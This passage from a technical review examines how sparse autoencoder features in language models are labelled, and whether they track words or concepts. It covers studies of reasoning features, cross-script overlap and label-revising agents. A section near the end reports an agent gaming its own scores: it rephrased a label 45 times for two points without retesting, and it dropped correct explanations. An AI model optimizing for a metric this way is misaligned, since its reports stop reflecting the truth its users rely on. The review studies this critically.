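Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction alone, much as He and colleagues did. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia's for features of Gemma 3 27B. In several cases, the feature's strongest activations are all on one word, and Neuronpedia's label describes the meaning of that word:

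| Most active word | Neuronpedia's label | Label from the decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| forever | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| sometimes | introduces contingencies | sometimes |
| nasty | describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty |
| lively | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |
| utmost | utmost care, respect, or seriousness | utmost importance |

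If the "forever" feature is limited to that word, someone who used it to search for text about permanence would miss every passage that expresses the idea differently. The labels from the decoder direction aren't always better. "Lively atmosphere" and "utmost importance" add meaning too. "Lively", for example, is also the most active word in passages about debates and music.

Meng and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate differences between the labels, so the table doesn't show how common the error is. The evidence also comes only from top examples. A feature whose strongest activations are all on "forever" could still activate weakly on "eternal", which would make Neuronpedia's label partly right. Replacing "forever" with other words in the same passages would show whether the feature also responds to them.

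They also checked 200 random features from another layer of the same model by hand. For 155 of them, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45. They don't report how many of the 22 inaccurate labels named a concept where a word would have been enough.

### What pushes labels towards words or concepts

Several parts of the usual pipeline favour labels about words, including the small number of passages given to the explainer. Suppose a feature for permanence is active on "forever" in nine passages out of ten and on other expressions in the tenth. An explainer given ten of these passages at random has a 35 percent chance of getting only "forever". With 40 passages, the chance is 1.5 percent. If the explainer is given only the top examples, even 40 may not help, because "forever" could account for all the strongest activations.

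Short windows leave out much of what a passage is about, so the marked word may be the clearest thing the passages share, and the marking draws further attention to it. A list of tokens can then score well in fuzzing, because the scorer often needs only that list to recognize the correct marks. Detection can expose such a label if the tokens are common, as it did with the linking verbs, but it is less likely to for a rarer word such as "forever", because random inactive passages seldom contain it.

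Other parts of the pipeline make conceptual explanations more likely. Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer for a summary instead of a list of the marked words, which makes sense for a feature active on many different words. But if "forever" is the only word marked in the examples, the explainer may follow the instruction by describing what the word means. A more capable explainer is likely to make such a description more convincing.

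### Choosing candidates for reasoning features

Reasoning is harder to test than permanence because it can take many sentences and no single word expresses it. Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning. They often find them by looking for features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. However, such solutions also contain words like "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature for one of these words could pass the same test.

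Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that they had found in this way. They took 1,000 texts from a collection of maths solutions called s1K, 1,000 from a collection of reasoning about general questions, and 1,000 from the Pile as ordinary text. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

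$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ is the feature's average activation on reasoning text, $\bar{a}_N$ is its average on ordinary text, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. The candidates were the 100 features with the highest $d$. In the main experiments, their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text.

The candidates are not a random sample of the SAE's features, so the results don't measure how many features in general depend on words. The description of the data suggests that Ma and colleagues kept only the start of each text, where the writer restates the problem and announces a plan. If so, features for checking an answer or abandoning an approach had less chance of being selected, because those steps usually come later.

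For each layer of Gemma 3, the 100 candidates from the maths solutions and the 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 features in common. This suggests that most of the candidates aren't about reasoning in general.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation, and the most active pairs and triples of tokens. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages of ordinary text and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 unchanged passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start of the passage or replacing three existing words, and kept the result of the method with the largest effect. The table shows their categories and the share of candidates in each over the 14 main configurations. A configuration is one layer of one model with one of the two reasoning collections.

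| Category | Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p$ < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

In each of these configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates reacted at least weakly. Six more configurations used three other models, and two more repeated an earlier configuration with a different way of ranking the features. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43 to 96 percent.

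The effect depended heavily on the model. For the maths solutions, 58 to 66 percent of the candidates from Gemma 3 4B were fully token-driven, compared with at most 8 percent in the two Gemma 2 models.

If activations were normally distributed, a weak effect ($d$ = 0.2) would mean that a passage with inserted tokens has a higher activation than an unchanged one only about 56 percent of the time. A $d$ of 0.8 would raise this to 71 percent. Keeping the best of eight methods also makes the effects look larger, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of even 0.2.

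In one configuration, the inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost as high as the 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues conclude that a few tokens are enough to reproduce the activations seen on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few features with very high activations probably dominate the averages.

The test also has a more basic problem, because inserting a word can insert its meaning. A true feature for permanence should become active when someone adds "forever" to a passage about gardening. The problem is less serious for reasoning, because three words scattered through a passage don't amount to a logical deduction. But when a single word can express a concept, the test can't distinguish a feature for the concept from a feature for the word. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have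 to insert other words for the same concept, chosen without looking at the feature's activations.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The next test covered features that had not reacted to inserted tokens, up to 20 per configuration. Gemini 3 Pro read a feature's top tokens and some of its activating passages, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. In each round, it wrote five passages that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also wrote five paraphrases of activating passages, meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

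A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature at less than 5 percent of that maximum. The process stopped when Gemini had found three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

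It classified none of the 248 features from the main experiments as genuine, and none of another 117 from the three other models. One feature was active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", whether the writer was planning an answer or looking for a suitcase at an airport. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in advice on packing china.

These two examples are convincing because the features follow particular words closely. Other examples are less clear. Some passages meant to contain no reasoning do contain practical reasoning, such as one in which a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Many paraphrases also leave out the first person. For example, a passage beginning "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" became "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic." A feature for someone planning their next step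 should not activate on the second version. The results are therefore better evidence against the label "reasoning" than against all labels that name a concept.

Ma and colleagues didn't try the procedure on a feature already known to track a concept, so we don't know how often such a feature would pass. As an earlier section explained, features in very wide SAEs stay off on about one in seven new texts that resemble their examples. At that rate, 50 paraphrases would include at least three failures 98 percent of the time, so almost any feature would fail if the process ran for all ten rounds. But it usually ended within two rounds, and the ten paraphrases in those rounds would include at least three failures only about 15 percent of the time. The candidates therefore probably depended on wording more than ordinary unreliability can explain.

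In a final check, Ma and colleagues strengthened each of the top three features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B while the model answered questions. They added the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by twice the feature's maximum activation, to the model's internal activity.

| Feature | AIME, competition maths | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
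| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent is large, although they describe the changes as minimal or harmful. The lower score is also below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. An intervention this strong might do the same with any feature, and they didn't test an unrelated one for comparison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning, and they also regard steering as an unreliable test of this.

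### Why a sparsity penalty might keep the cue and lose the content

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for words. They suppose that the model's internal activity during reasoning has two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction $v_1$. The other is the content of the reasoning, which is different every time and is spread over $m$ other directions. The activity is then

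$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $a$ is the strength of the cue and $b$ is the strength of the content. The vector $g$ is random, with an independent normal component of variance $1/m$ in each of the $m$ directions. The average squared length of $g$ is 1, however large $m$ is.

They assume an ideal decoder $W$ that has exactly one column for each of these directions, all at right angles to one another. The activations $z$ are the ones that minimize

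$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. If $x_i$ is the component of $h$ in direction $i$, the solution is

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\bigl(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0\bigr)$$

The penalty therefore moves every component towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue has a single component of size $a$, so it remains only if $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. The components of the content have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{m}$, so fewer of them exceed $\lambda/2$ as $m$ grows.

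The theorem puts a limit on how much of the content remains, measured by average squared length:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{content}} \rVert_2^2}{b^2} \le \frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

Here $\phi(u)$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, which is proportional to $e^{-u^2/2}$. For a fixed ratio $\lambda/b$, the limit therefore falls exponentially as $m$ grows. The proof also contains an exact formula for the share that remains, with $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution:

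$$2\bigl[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\bigr]$$

The table shows the results for $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, which makes the threshold 0.25.

| Directions $m$ | Typical component | Upper limit on the share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue with $a = 1$ shrinks to 0.75 and so keeps 56 percent of its squared length, whatever $m$ is. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. The share of the content that is kept approaches zero as $m$ grows if the number of active features is fixed.

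The result depends on spreading the content evenly across the 144 directions. If each piece of reasoning instead used just one direction, perhaps one for splitting a problem into cases or one for checking a sum, the content would have a single component of size 1 and keep 56 percent of its squared length, the same as the cue. A real SAE learns its directions from data and could find directions like these if the same steps recur.

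The theorem explains why an SAE may favour what is constant over what varies, but only experiments can show whether the constant part is a word or a concept. If the model had one direction that meant "this is reasoning", that direction would be the same in every solution and could take the place of $v_1$. The SAE would keep it for the same reason it keeps "wait". Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a simplified motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

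### Evidence for abstract features

Some features respond to more than particular words. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Words or pieces of words can't explain its activity on pictures.

More recent work has measured how common this kind of overlap is between languages and scripts. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A simple rule converts one into the other without changing the words, but the model's tokenizer splits the two versions into entirely different tokens. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence and measured the overlap between two sets of features $F$ and $F'$ with the Jaccard index:

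$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. These are the averages over five Gemma 3 models:

| Pair of Serbian sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different alphabets | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different alphabets | 0.28 |

Paraphrases in the same alphabet, including those in English, had an average overlap of about 0.54. Changing every token therefore changed the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. Overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The study used only 30 sets of sentences. The last token of a sentence is often a full stop in both alphabets, which may explain some of the overlap between unrelated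 sentences.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated the work with 300 professionally translated sentences and added a harder comparison, between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which differ in language, alphabet and wording. In Gemma 3 27B, the features active on these pairs had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 15 features are active on each sentence, the paraphrases share about eight and unrelated sentences share three or four. The overlap between paraphrases was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57.

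Karne then tested individual Neuronpedia labels that named some kind of content. The features with these labels were all active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
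| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature for a particular English word couldn't be active on most of the Serbian sentences, so many of these features probably track something about meaning. But the labels don't show where the features stop working. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

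Karne selected only features that had been active on both an English and a Russian version, which partly explains the gap between English and Serbian. It can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, which played no part in the selection. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data. Serbian is rare on the web, and Cyrillic is the less common of its two alphabets there.

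Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They studied features that are active mainly in one language and compared texts in their normal script with the same texts converted into the Latin alphabet. For Hindi, the two versions shared almost none of these features. For other languages written in non-Latin scripts, the overlap was typically below 0.3, and the converted texts shared almost no features with English.

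The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can have some features that depend on how a language is written and others that depend on what a sentence means. Verma and colleagues looked only at features that distinguish one language from others, which are the most likely to depend on spelling, while Karne counted all the features active on a sentence. Automatically converted Hindi is also less familiar to a model than either form of Serbian.

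Activity in several languages doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, however. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* lists six features that are active on the full stop or colon just before an answer. It attributes this to the final answers always being numbers, whatever the language. Digits and punctuation marks can be the same in several languages, so a test for a concept needs versions of the text that share no relevant tokens.

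### A procedure for one feature

Someone labeling an important feature can combine these tests. The first step is to sample activations across the full range of strengths and calculate what share falls on the most common token, counting "forever" and "Forever" as one. A share above 90 percent suggests that the feature represents a word, although the corpus may just contain few other ways to express the concept. A low share means that the feature responds to several tokens, which could express one concept or be unrelated.

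The next step is to insert the most common token into about 50 unrelated passages, and a different word of similar frequency into the same passages as a control. Some passages should use the token in another sense, as in "The queue took forever". If the feature is active in nearly all the passages with the token, the token is enough to activate it. If the feature stays off, it also requires some kind of context.

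Replacing a word with synonyms can test whether a feature responds to the word itself or to its meaning. In the activating passages, "forever" can become "eternally", "permanently" or "for all time", with an unrelated word such as "nearby" as a control. The activation may move to another token, so it is best to record the highest value from the replaced word onwards.

The last step is to paraphrase whole passages without any of the feature's top tokens. A person or a second language model should check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning, including who is speaking and what they are trying to do. Even a good concept feature may fail on a few paraphrases. At the rate of one in seven, two or three failures in 20 would be normal.

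The results determine which label is justified. In this table, "on" means that the feature is active in most of the passages, and the example labels are invented.

| Word inserted | Synonyms | Paraphrases | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | The word "forever" |
| Off | Off | Off | "Forever" in wedding vows |
| On | On | Off | "Forever", "eternally" and similar adverbs |
| On | On | On | Things that last for all time |
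| Off | On | On | Promises that something will last for all time |

The second row applies only if most of the activation is on one token and the activating passages clearly share a context. If the activation is spread over many tokens and all three tests fail, it is better to leave the feature unlabelled and check whether it depends on more distant text.

A label for a concept should also name the languages tested. If all the paraphrases were in English, the evidence supports at most "things that last for all time, in English". Anyone who wants to use the feature on other languages can translate the same passages and repeat the last step.

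## Testing and revising explanations with generated text

The tests for the "forever" feature can run without a person. A language model can write the test sentences, a program can feed them to the subject model, and the language model can rewrite the label when the results contradict it. People usually call systems that repeat these steps agents. They have a clear advantage over an explainer that only reads recorded passages because they can try text that the corpus may not contain.

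### Texts that fit the label and texts that nearly fit

The loop begins with an ordinary label based on activating passages. From this label, a language model writes a set $P$ of texts that fit it and a set $B$ of near misses that don't. The program then records the feature's activation $a(x)$ on each text. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, turns the results into two rates and combines them:

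$$\text{Act} = \frac{|\{x \in P : a(x) > \tau\}|}{|P|} \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{|\{x \in B : a(x) \le \tau\}|}{|B|} \qquad S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the activation above which the feature counts as on. Act is a generation score with a threshold, and it falls when a label is too broad. Bnd falls when a label is too narrow, because the feature is then on in some of the near misses. These are invented results for three labels of the "stop" feature, with five texts of each kind:

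| Label | Texts that fit and activate the feature | Near misses that leave it off | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.57 |
| The phrase "can't stop" | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.89 |
| "Stop" after a negation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

The narrow label loses points only because one of its near misses was "don't stop". If the writer had thought only of bus stops and stop signs, the label would have scored 1.00. The input score is therefore a good test for labels that are too broad, but it detects narrow ones only if the writer happens to include a near miss like "don't stop".

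DAFI also uses the results to decide what to change. If Act is low, it narrows the label to the pattern it has observed and writes new texts. If Bnd is low, it adds explicit exclusions to the label and writes harder near misses. Exclusions help when the label was so vague that the "near misses" fitted it. But if the feature is on in text that lies outside the label, the label should be wider, and adding an exclusion makes it worse.

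*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier agent that starts with four competing labels for each feature instead of one. After each test, the agent can accept, reject or refine a label, or keep it and write a different text to find out why the prediction failed. For one feature, from a transcoder for Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's method gave a label about English negative contractions with "n't". The top examples all contained "can't", but they couldn't show whether other contractions also activated the feature. The agent wrote sentences with "won't" and "don't", and the feature stayed at zero on both, so the final label covers only "can't".

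Keeping several labels also helps with features that have more than one meaning. For another Qwen feature, the agent ended with two labels, one for the word "amnesty" and one for a few words containing "mst", such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". It had also tested "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which contain the same letters, and excluded them.

### One label through four revisions

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports enough detail about its system, InterpAgent, for readers to follow a label through every revision. For each version of a label, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 controls that shouldn't. It ranks the versions on seven measures, identifies where the best one is weak, and writes another.

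One feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B began with a label about knowledge and technology. In the table, Cohen's $d$ compares activations on texts that should activate the feature with activations on the controls. A lower average rank is better.

| Version | Label, shortened | $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label | Expressions of knowledge, especially about technology | 0.00 | 4.07 |
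| Revision 1 | Colloquial French in informal discussions of technology | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 2 | Informal French about technology and online communication | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Revision 3 | Informal French phrases about technology and troubleshooting | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Revision 4 | Informal French about technology and practical matters | 1.39 | 3.21 |

English texts about technology activated the feature no more than their controls did, while French texts on the same subject clearly activated it. The original explanation had not mentioned the language, and the first revision corrected this after one round of testing.

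The later revisions are less convincing. Revisions 1 and 3 mean almost the same thing, but $d$ is 2.24 for one and −0.72 for the other. The difference must come mostly from the texts the model happened to write, so a single set of 24 texts is too small to choose between similar labels. All four revisions also kept "technology" from the first label, but the published results don't show that a text must be about technology to activate the feature. An obvious next test would be informal French about cooking.

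Revision 2 also ranks first only because of a questionable measure. InterpAgent's version of fuzzing marks one or two random tokens in each activating passage, and a label scores higher the more often the scorer accepts the marks. Random marks are usually wrong, so a precise label should score close to zero. Revision 2 scored 0.75 and the others scored 0. Without this measure, revisions 1 and 2 are tied in the published figures.

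When two labels with different meanings do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. For example, it gave one feature the labels "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". Two specific labels are more useful than one vague label that covers both meanings, although noisy tests could also produce a tie.

### How much revision improves the labels

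In the main InterpAgent result, a revised label ranked above the first one for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper concludes that revision consistently beats a single attempt.

However, there were four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would be best 80 percent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that rate. With GPT-4o mini, the original label was best 37 percent of the time, nearly twice the 20 percent expected by chance, so its revisions were on average worse than its originals. Single features such as the French one show that revision can help a lot, but these figures don't show that it usually does. A fair test would compare one final label with the original on new texts.

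Han and colleagues came closer to this comparison by running their agent and Neuronpedia's method with the same explainer, GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in each of three subject models. In their test with generated text, a text counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the feature's top ten examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 0.59 for the agent's labels and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's single-attempt labels. In simulation on recorded passages that the explainer hadn't seen, the agent's labels raised the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.71.

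The gain is larger on the test that resembles the agent's own feedback, since the agent accepts a label when text written from that label activates the feature. Some of the gain is still likely to be real, because simulation scores improved or stayed level in every layer. With only ten features per layer, the figures for individual layers are very uncertain.

*From Input to Output* compares DAFI with SAGE on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B:

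| Method | Act | Bnd | Input score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.76 million |

DAFI uses slightly fewer tokens than SAGE, though it also describes the feature's effect on the model's output and how that effect relates to what activates the feature. Most of its lead over SAGE is in near misses, which DAFI prompts the explainer to consider from the start. Before any revision, DAFI's labels scored 82.1 percent, higher than SAGE's finished labels, and revision added 9.3 points.

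Some of those 9.3 points are probably luck, because DAFI keeps the best of up to ten rounds and reports that round's scores. It also seems to use only about five texts of each kind. With five texts, a rate can be 0.6 or 0.8 but nothing in between, which would explain why raising the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.8 didn't change how many labels passed. With five texts of each kind, a label whose true rates are both 0.7 would reach 0.8 on both in 28 percent of attempts. Over three attempts, about the average number of rounds, it would pass at least once 63 percent of the time, even if it never improved.

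A general coding agent can do the same job, but it uses many more tokens. With no budget limit, Claude Code running on the same language model as DAFI reached an input score of 94.0 percent on 25 features, using 13.3 million tokens per feature. It scored 84.0 percent when its budget was roughly matched to DAFI's.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi revise labels using hard negatives found in real text, so the test isn't limited to examples a writer can imagine. They write each label as a set of components, so that it can describe a feature with several meanings, and revise it in a tree, where one label can have several revised versions. They report that both changes improve the labels. However, a corpus may not contain the counterexample needed to decide whether a label is right, whereas a language model can write one on request.

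An agent can also use counterexamples only to reject a label, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did with features for reasoning. Rejecting a label is easier than finding the right one, because a few good counterexamples are enough.

### Trying every token in the vocabulary

Agents normally get their first activating passages from a scan of a corpus, which is a lot of work for one feature in an SAE that nobody has scanned. DAFI can instead use short-context token probing. The program puts each ordinary token in the subject model's vocabulary directly after the marker that opens a text and records which tokens activate the feature. Gemma 2 2B has 255,994 such tokens, so the scan covers 511,988 positions (two per token, counting the marker), compared with about 4.7 million for the passages on Neuronpedia.

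The scan gives the agent less information at first. Labels based on it had an initial input score of 72.7 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for labels based on Neuronpedia's passages. After revision, the scores were 88.5 and 91.4 percent.

A feature that needs context may not respond to any single token. Feature 3450 in layer 18 was at zero for the entire vocabulary. The agent then put "Despite" before the token and tried 50,000 random tokens, and four of them activated the feature. A second scan of the full vocabulary with "Despite" found 39:

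| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Any token alone | 0 |
| Despite soundness | 9.75 |
| Despite flawless | 9.06 |
| Despite reassurance | 6.75 |

The same tokens had no effect alone, so the added context must have made the difference. The label "something good after 'Despite'" is probably too broad. It fits "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance", which are all favourable, but a vocabulary of this size contains far more than 39 favourable words.

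This method finds a context only if the agent tries it. "Despite" is a single word next to the token, but a feature that depends on a mention of a river 90 tokens earlier would be much harder to find. In the experiment with 100 features, only five needed extra scans, but those 29 scans covered 8.3 million positions. At that average rate, probing covers fewer positions than the corpus scan for up to about 50 features and more after that. If an SAE's activations are already on Neuronpedia, the user doesn't need to run the corpus scan.

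Probing can also reveal tokens that the recorded passages lack. Neuronpedia's 45 passages for feature 1830 in the same layer mostly show it active on "the". The scan found 22 tokens that appear in none of those passages, led by "InThe" at 40.25 and "inthe" at 29.00, followed by "Nei" at 21.75 and other Italian words for "in the". Similar forms appeared in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The narrowest label, about Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", has the same weakness as the "can't stop" label, but for a real feature: it got a perfect input score although it leaves out the two strongest tokens.

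### Where single-attempt labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent for the same purpose and found no improvement. Their post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, is also useful for its account of what goes wrong with ordinary labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne had Delphi label the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, and judged the labels by hand. They wanted a label to cover most activations, be short, survive edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels, or 38 percent, failed:

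| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input of a feature that is really about the output | 7 | A feature that predicts words related to applications |
| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words of days and times, where 14 words were enough |

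With only 50 features, the true share could be between about 26 and 52 percent. The share also depends on the standard, since an 89-word label can still be accurate.

The agent has a tool for each fault. It can look at activations of every strength, see which tokens a feature promotes, change the feature's activation while the model writes, and run Delphi's scores on its own labels. The most useful tool writes test sentences. For a feature that activates on words including "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature did not activate on them, which showed that it was about recorded evidence. The agent's labels were clearly better on some of the features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had labeled a feature for words about television as a feature for the preposition "on".

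### Experts who scored worse than the software

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared the agent and Delphi with the human experts mentioned earlier, on 27 features. In their summary, the experts' 58 percent is for detection alone, while the agent's 82 percent and Delphi's 84 percent are averages of three scores. These are the separate results:

| Author of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average |
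|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts are still last on embedding similarity, but they are less than two points behind. That score depends on the label's subject, while detection and fuzzing require a language model to apply the label as a rule. The experts lost nearly all their points on those two tests.

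The first feature shows how this happens. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5 percent. The expert found that the feature is also active on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date". The expert's label, which listed these along with "so far", scored 59 percent. But every passage that contains "so far" also fits the expert's label. With both labels applied correctly, the longer one could score much lower only if many of the inactive passages contained "thus far" or "to date", and those phrases are rare. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, almost certainly misapplied the longer label.

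Two other labels scored lower than Delphi's for different reasons. For the feature that predicts words related to applications, the expert's label described the prediction and scored 55 percent on detection, against 85.5 percent for Delphi's description of the input. Detection was not meant to test labels that describe predictions. A label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5 percent, well below chance, so the scorer was rejecting many passages it should have accepted.

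Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations for the results. One is that many features have no clean meaning, so no label can score much higher than Delphi's. The other is that the scorer gives lower scores to labels with accurate qualifications. More than 98 percent of activations are weaker than the top examples and much noisier, so a label that covers them needs qualifications that are hard for a scorer to apply.

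The best evidence that the features set a limit comes from token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The last column uses the highest of the three scores for each feature.

| Token concentration | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
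| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Diffuse features, which are spread over many tokens, get lower scores from every method. But the best of three labels doesn't set an upper limit on a feature's score, because a fourth might do better. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Diffuse features may just be harder to describe in one attempt. Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) similarly suggest in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* that some features may seem uninterpretable because earlier studies asked for an explanation only once.

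The same table is evidence against the idea that the experts scored low because the features were hard to label. Five of the features should be easy, because one token accounts for at least half of the activation. The agent scored 91.6 percent on these and the experts scored 70.0 percent, even though the experts almost certainly noticed the word.

Diffuse features may well score lower because of the features themselves, while the scorer probably explains most of the gap between the experts and the software. But we don't know that the experts' labels were more accurate. The experts wrote them to meet the five criteria, and the only other evidence is some manual testing. Writing new sentences with "to date" and "thus far" would test the longer label directly, and rescoring with a stronger model could show how much of the penalty comes from using a small one.

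### Agents that learn the test

Because Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could see its scores, it began to optimize for them. As they revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, and its scores across features ended up correlated with Delphi's at 0.81. They had built a tool for changing a feature's activation to address one of the two most common faults, but the agent rarely used it, because a better description of the output doesn't raise a detection score.

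On one feature, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points without testing the feature again. In other runs, it found the right explanation partway through but replaced it with a worse one. The agent also lost track of early findings in long runs, and its labels improved when it could save observations and reread them before writing its answer.

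DAFI could have a similar problem. It stores repairs that worked and reuses them on later features. After it had worked on 120 features, the share of 50 held-out features that passed all its criteria rose from 58 to 92 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Some of this improvement must come from choosing tests better. But the language model that writes the descriptions also writes the test texts and judges the parts about output, so DAFI may also have become better at meeting its own criteria without describing the features any better.

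### Why the studies disagree about agents

The results depend heavily on what each study compared and how:

| Agent | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Neuronpedia's method with GPT-5 | Text written from the label | 0.59 against 0.30 |
| SAGE | Neuronpedia's method with GPT-5 | Simulation on recorded text | 0.71 against 0.64 |
| InterpAgent | Its own first label | Rank on seven measures | About chance, or worse |
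| DAFI | SAGE | Written text and near misses | 91.4% against 78.3% |
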